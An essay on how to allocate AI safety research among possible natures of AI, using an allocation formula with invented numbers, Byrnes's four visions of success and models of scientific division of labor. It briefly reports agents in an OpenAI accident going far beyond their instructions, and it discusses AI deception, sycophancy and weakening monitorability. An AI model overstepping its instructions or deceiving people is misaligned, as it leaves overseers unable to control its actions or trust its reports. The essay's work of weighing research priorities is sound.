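AI could help research answer sooner. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents working at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

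The good news is limited to problems where progress can be measured. Agents can try thousands of ideas when they can score the results, but someone must first identify the failure and find a way to measure it. No such measure exists for what kind of thing AI is. Losing the ability to monitor a system makes that question harder, because researchers then have less evidence about whether it has goals of its own.

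Faster safety research also gains little time if AI speeds up everything else in a laboratory equally. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, the research needed to control it would take six years, and a law requiring companies to use the results would take two. If AI makes both the safety research and the work leading to dangerous AI five times faster, the danger is 12 months away and the research will take a little over 14, so it will be about two months late instead of a year. The law would still take two years, so even if lawmakers started at once, they would finish a year late instead of three years early.

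## How to divide research among possible natures of a technology

Researchers who may run out of time can't study every possibility thoroughly, so someone has to decide how many people should work on each. In his interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson suggested listing the possible futures and devoting effort to each roughly in proportion to its probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wanted the adjustment for extreme consequences to be tentative, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is before exploring it. A scenario's importance also depends on how much early work could change the outcome, which also has to be guessed.

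### The rule as a formula

Hanson didn't derive his rule, but something close to it follows from an assumption about how research pays off. Suppose each doubling of effort on a possibility is worth the same amount, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. Returns of this kind are logarithmic. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of effort that goes to possibility *i*, the expected benefit is, apart from a constant,

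Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *x*<sub>*i*</sub>

The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the possibility, times what is at stake if it is true, times its tractability, which is how much a doubling of effort would then help. A little more effort on possibility *i* adds benefit at a rate of *w*<sub>*i*</sub>/*x*<sub>*i*</sub>. If this rate is higher for one possibility than for another, moving people to it increases the total. In the best division the rate is therefore the same everywhere, which means that each share is proportional to its weight:

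*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

The table applies this to three possible natures of AI, with invented numbers.

| | Tool | Institution-like system | Agent with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stakes | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Weight if all are equally tractable | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of effort | 15% | 37% | 49% |
| Weight if the agent case is only 0.3 as tractable | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
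| Share of effort | 22% | 56% | 22% |

If all three possibilities are equally tractable, the least likely one gets 49% of the effort despite having a probability of only 10%. Hanson would probably object that the whole increase comes from a guess about the stakes. But ignoring the stakes is risky too. If they really are 1, 5 and 20, dividing researchers by probability alone achieves only as much as the best division would with 47% fewer researchers. If the stakes are actually equal, the 15/37/49 split wastes almost exactly as much effort.

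Smaller errors do much less harm. Dividing the researchers equally among the three possibilities works about as well as the best division would with a tenth fewer researchers. A funder can therefore start with rough estimates, as long as they don't lead to a very lopsided division.

### Why the middle case can get the most

In the last row of the table, the institution-like system gets more than half the effort because it ranks highest on likelihood, seriousness and tractability combined, although it is neither the most likely possibility nor the most dangerous. The same reasoning could explain why Anthropic, which divided the future into three scenarios, expected its research to matter most in the intermediate one.

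The obvious criticism is that the most dangerous case then loses more than half its share just because it is hard. Estimates of tractability can also be self-fulfilling. A problem that few people have worked on has few established methods, so newcomers judge it hopeless and go elsewhere. If the agent case's tractability turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.3, its share would rise from 22% to 32%. Some exploratory work on a neglected problem is worthwhile just to find out how hard it is.

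AI may make this imbalance worse, because it mainly speeds up research whose results can be scored. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that people can hand such tasks even to an AI they don't fully trust. If AI made work on the institution-like case three times as tractable and left the rest unchanged, that case would get 79% of the effort. frmsaul hopes that people will instead leave the measurable work to AI and spend their time describing threats, designing new measures and interpreting surprising results. That would require research managers to move people away from the area where results are coming fastest.

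The assumption of logarithmic returns also matters a lot. If every researcher adds as much as the one before, the expected benefit is Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and everyone should work on the possibility with the greatest weight. With equal tractability, that is the agent case. If the agent case is only 0.3 times as tractable, everyone should study institution-like systems. The switch happens at 0.75, so raising the guess from 0.74 to 0.76 would move every researcher from institution-like systems to agents. It would be foolish to let a whole field's research depend on such a small change in a guess.

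Logarithmic returns are unrealistic in the other direction. They make the first hour of work on any possibility infinitely valuable, so every possibility gets some research, however implausible it is. In practice, some research is useless below a certain size because it needs a full team or expensive computers.

A researcher choosing a career has a simpler problem, because one person hardly changes the division. Suppose 40 people are studying AI as a tool, 50 as something like an institution and 10 as an agent, and all three cases are equally tractable. Dividing each case's weight by the number of people studying it gives 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, so the next person would do more than six times as much good on the agent case as on either of the others. Someone who thinks a field is neglecting a danger should therefore say how many people already work on that danger, as well as how serious it is.

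### When people dispute the probabilities

The formula requires probabilities, and nobody can agree on them for AI. Suppose an optimist gives the tool, institution and agent cases probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, while a pessimist gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Even if they agree about the stakes and think all three cases are equally tractable, the optimist would spend 70% of the budget on the tool case, and the pessimist would spend 88% on the agent case. The formula doesn't settle their disagreement about what AI is, so they still disagree about how to divide the budget. It helps even less with the catch-all, because people have neither a reliable probability for it nor a way to judge its tractability.

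A compromise between the optimist and the pessimist loses less than it might appear to, so each has a good reason to accept the average of their two plans instead of fighting for the whole budget. The optimist would think the average is as bad as losing 27% of the budget, and the pessimist would think it is as bad as losing 35%. If the pessimist's plan were adopted in full, the optimist would think 95% of the budget was wasted, and if the optimist's plan were adopted in full, the pessimist would put the waste at 78%.

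Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to mixing policies hardly applies to research, because one project rarely undoes another. A study of how workers use chatbots doesn't stop anyone from studying deception in AI agents.

### Other ways to choose

Funders can avoid some of the dispute by paying for work that is useful whatever AI turns out to be. When research is divided in the best way, one more researcher is equally valuable in each of the three fields. A project that helps all three is therefore better than specialized work if it is more than a third as effective in each field as work specialized in that field. Keeping better records of what AI systems do might meet this threshold, since researchers could use them to detect a faulty tool, a chain of failures across many systems or an agent pursuing its own goals.

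Another option is research to distinguish between the possibilities. This can be very valuable, because people who knew what AI was could all work on the right problem. With the equally tractable cases in the table, a study that used a fifth of the budget would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 22% chance of settling the question before people spent the rest. That threshold may be hard to reach, because evidence that separates the main views of AI has been scarce. A result that only shifts the odds slightly is also worth much less than a complete answer.

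Some people would focus on the case where their effort matters most. A card player who can win only if the last card is an ace should play as though it will be. Researchers might assume that there is enough time and that the problem has a solution, since their work is useless otherwise. Making one such assumption is sensible, but people tend to add more. A plan that needs three independent assumptions to hold, each with a 50% chance, has only a one in eight chance of being relevant.

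Finally, concern about the worst case is a better reason to make sure somebody studies it than to spend the whole budget on it. A very cautious funder might fund only the worst case, which in the table is the agent case, even if research on it could achieve nothing.

### Four visions of success

People usually start a research agenda with a picture of how advanced AI could turn out well, rather than with a table of weights, and then work on what that picture requires. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes four such pictures, which he calls caricatures, in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024).

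| Vision | What people assume | What they work on | A main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs | Advanced AI will resemble language models and do what its supervisors want | Understanding how models work inside, human oversight, safety tests, company commitments | Somebody builds an autonomous AI that seeks power |
| Autonomous AIs | AI will be more like a person or an animal, learning as it goes and doing what it thinks best | Giving AI good motives, copying human brains in software, secure simulations for testing | Everything depends on the AI's values |
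| Enhanced human brains | People can become clever enough to solve the problem, or merge with AI | Brain-computer interfaces, genetic enhancement | The improvements come too late or are too small |
| No advanced AI | Nobody should build it, or nobody should build it yet | Public campaigns, new laws, tracking computer chips | A delay is useful only if people prepare another plan |

An autonomous AI differs from a helper in acting on its own judgment about what is good, not in how much it does alone. An AI that designs a better solar cell is close to a helper even if it rents a laboratory, orders the parts and runs the experiments, because its makers know what they want from it. Byrnes contrasts this with an AI built by religious fundamentalists that notices an error in their beliefs and talks them out of it. That AI is autonomous even though it only thinks and chats. Oversight methods designed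 for the first AI would be little help in deciding whether to trust the second.

Byrnes thinks most safety researchers who work on machine learning, including those at the companies that build language models, have the helper vision in mind. He wants more people to plan for autonomous AI, which he expects to arrive whether or not it is a good idea. He doesn't much like that future, but he points out that preparing for it is different from trying to bring it about. His project is to work out which innate drives make people care about friendship and compassion, so that developers could give an AI something similar.

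The usual reply is that helper AIs, or people with enhanced brains, can deal with autonomous AI later. Byrnes accepts this as one plan among several, but warns that these successors may be only slightly more competent than today's researchers, may have less time, and may arrive too late to help. In terms of the formula, people who rely on them are betting that tractability will rise before the deadline.

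Several readers doubted that the visions are separate. One argued that helper AIs might work for the equivalent of many months without talking to a person. Speeding up research thirtyfold would require AI to do at least 97% of the tasks, because if people did more than a thirtieth of the work at their old speed, that part alone would take too long. The accident at OpenAI supports this doubt, since the agents went far beyond their instructions. Byrnes also says that people imagine helpers under close human supervision when they think about safety, but working at superhuman speed when they think about competition, and don't notice that the two may be incompatible.

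Overlap between the visions makes research easier to divide, because some projects are useful for more than one. Secure simulations would be useful for both helpers and autonomous AIs, though Byrnes thinks they would be more useful for the latter. Mapping the connections in human brains would help both people who want to copy brains in software and people who want to understand human kindness. Ambitious brain-computer interfaces are essential for merging people with AI but only slightly useful for copying a brain, so money spent on them mainly supports one vision.

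### Why a field can do better than its members' best guesses

Each researcher joins whichever of these visions seems most promising, and no central planner assigns them. Philosophers of science have studied whether this leads to a good division of labor. Philip Kitcher raised the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), asking whether scientists who each choose sensibly might do badly as a group.

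Suppose a molecule has one of two structures, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and 100 chemists are trying to find out which. A team of 100 would confirm a correct theory 95% of the time, and a team of 50 would do so 90% of the time. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the chance of finding the structure is 66.5%. If they split equally between the two theories, the chance is 90%, but half the chemists would be working on a theory they think is probably wrong.

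Selfish motives can solve the problem. Suppose the members of the successful team share a prize equally. A chemist on a team of 100 would get little of it, so joining a small rival team may pay better even though its theory is less likely. If each team is large enough to be almost sure of confirming a correct theory, people stop switching when about 70 work on the likelier theory and 30 on the other. Conor Mayo-Wilson and colleagues explain that several philosophers have concluded that people who want credit may divide their work better than people who want only the truth. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, which credits the first person to make a discovery, also encourages a good division of work.

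The 70/30 result matches the first half of Hanson's rule, that effort should be proportional to probability. It leaves out the extra weight he gives to extreme consequences, because the chemists' prize is the same whichever theory is right. People who study AI for credit similarly have little reason to give catastrophic possibilities extra attention, and a catastrophe would probably prevent anyone from collecting a prize. Funders who care about the stakes would have to pay more for work on the dangerous cases.

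Kitcher's and Strevens's results also depend on scientists knowing how likely each project is to succeed and how many others are working on it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reports on his *Division of Cognitive Labor* project page that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and the models behaved in qualitatively different ways. They concluded that the models could not support the claim that the priority rule produces the best division of labor. The assumptions about what scientists know hold even less well in AI than in chemistry, because people dispute the chances of success and companies keep much of their research secret.

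#### Giving up too early

Another danger is that everyone sees the same discouraging result and abandons a good idea. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show that a scientific community can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. He also found a trade-off between reliability and speed.

Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Five laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients, and drop it if it cures fewer than half. If they pool their results, there is about a 6% chance that bad luck makes all five drop it, after which nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If each laboratory sees only its own results, the chance that all five drop it is about 1 in 8,000. But there is a 60% chance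 that at least one laboratory drops it, and that laboratory's patients will keep getting the worse treatment until it learns that the new one is better.

The standard historical example is research on stomach ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) examines the received view of why scientists abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. On that view, the main reason was a large mid-century study by the gastroenterologist Palmer, which suggested that no bacteria could be found in the human stomach. Other researchers later revived the idea and discovered that a bacterium is the major cause. If a few stubborn scientists had kept looking, they might have found it decades earlier.

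Poor communication among researchers helps only under certain conditions, mainly when the options are hard to tell apart, so its benefit doesn't justify a general practice of hiding results. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) warns that the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works. A ten-year delay might be acceptable for ulcers if the alternative was a permanent mistake, but with AI, people might reach the right answer when it is too late to change course.

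Philosophers also disagree about whether diversity helps. Weisberg and Muldoon compared scientists to explorers searching a landscape for peaks they can't see from a distance, where those who avoid other people's routes benefit. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, reply that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that dividing the work helps people gain knowledge. This criticism doesn't refute the simpler point about the chemists, that somebody should work on an alternative when it has a real chance of being right and extra people would add little to the crowded project.

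### Whether anyone can pick winners

Dividing research among several possibilities would be unnecessary if experts could identify the best research in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well experts can do this for AI safety. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

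Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion helped only when a researcher reported strong confidence. For those judgments, agreement with people outside the discussion rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimated agreement on these 92 pairs at 77%.

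The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of these pairs, and no other model did clearly better than chance. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to talk to a colleague. A member of the team agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may not be enough to form a considered opinion.

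The 77% figure measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right, so they could all be wrong together. It also comes from pairs chosen because one proposal looked clearly better to somebody. Even if we generously treat agreement as accuracy, picking the better proposal has limited value. Suppose one of two proposals is worth 3 and the other 1. Choosing by coin toss yields 2 on average, with 53% accuracy 2.06, and with 77% accuracy 2.54. A funder would do well to reject the clearly bad proposals and not worry much about ranking the rest.

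Baig and colleagues also classified why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about matters like how well a technique would generalize or how future AI would behave. Another 21% of cases came from different views on how to judge or combine importance, tractability and novelty. So two of the largest sources of disagreement concern the kinds of judgments the allocation formula uses as inputs.

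The human proposals that inspired the test all came from three areas of experimental safety research, so *TASTE* did not cover the choice between studying AI as a tool and studying it as an agent. That choice is probably harder, because researchers in different camps share fewer assumptions than ten people from the same field.

Experts also struggled to agree in other experiments when two proposals were both good. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports on 60 comparisons between an AI's proposals and ones based on published papers. Each side won 25, and 10 were ties. The three judges, graduate students who had reviewed for conferences, were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of the comparisons, depending on what they were judging.

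AI could affect the diversity of research if people let it choose their projects. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 choices between next steps, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers. In some cases, models consistently preferred a different direction from the one the original researchers had chosen, and several models shared some of these preferences. If thousands of AI agents share a preference, they could all give up on the same good idea, as the five laboratories might. But an unusual idea isn't necessarily a good one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with research later published by people, and expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared.

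### Warning as another use of the budget

Warning the public uses some of the same money and staff as research, so the formula can include it as a separate entry. Byrnes already lists campaigning and drafting laws as the work for people who want no advanced AI.

In the case where research on agents is only 0.3 as tractable, the budget could also fund a public warning. If the warning would help only when AI is an agent, and is 0.5 as tractable because persuading governments is hard but easier than the technical problem, its weight is 0.1 × 20 × 0.5, or 1.0. The best division then gives 16% to research on tools, 41% to institution-like systems, 16% to agents and 27% to the warning. The agent case now gets 43% of the budget in total, compared with 22% when research was the only option. Someone who thinks a danger is too hard to study therefore shouldn't conclude that it deserves little effort,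 since warning people may be more tractable.

A false alarm can waste trust and a frightening one can start a race, but this calculation counts only the benefits of a warning. It also assumes that more spending always makes a warning more effective. A short statement by respected people may achieve most of what a long campaign would, with little time or money. DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter about pacing AI. Signing it need not have taken much time from their research. MIRI made a much larger commitment when it decided to put public communication ahead of research.

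A warning can also change the size of the budget. If a warning uses 5% of the money, but donors or governments respond by increasing the remaining 95% by more than about 5.3%, research ends up with more money than it would have had without the warning. A warning that makes the subject look disreputable would reduce the budget.

Hanson worries more about attention than about money. He told AI Impacts that 100 researchers on AI risk might be justified, particularly if their work also advanced other fields, but that people who care about the future spent far too much of their thinking on the topic. He said tens or hundreds of thousands of them were talking about AI risk when they could do little about it, while hardly anyone was exploring alternatives such as the one in his book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains do most of the work. His complaint made more sense when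 he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. By his own rule, AI should get more attention as it becomes more likely, though some attention should still go to futures that few people are discussing.
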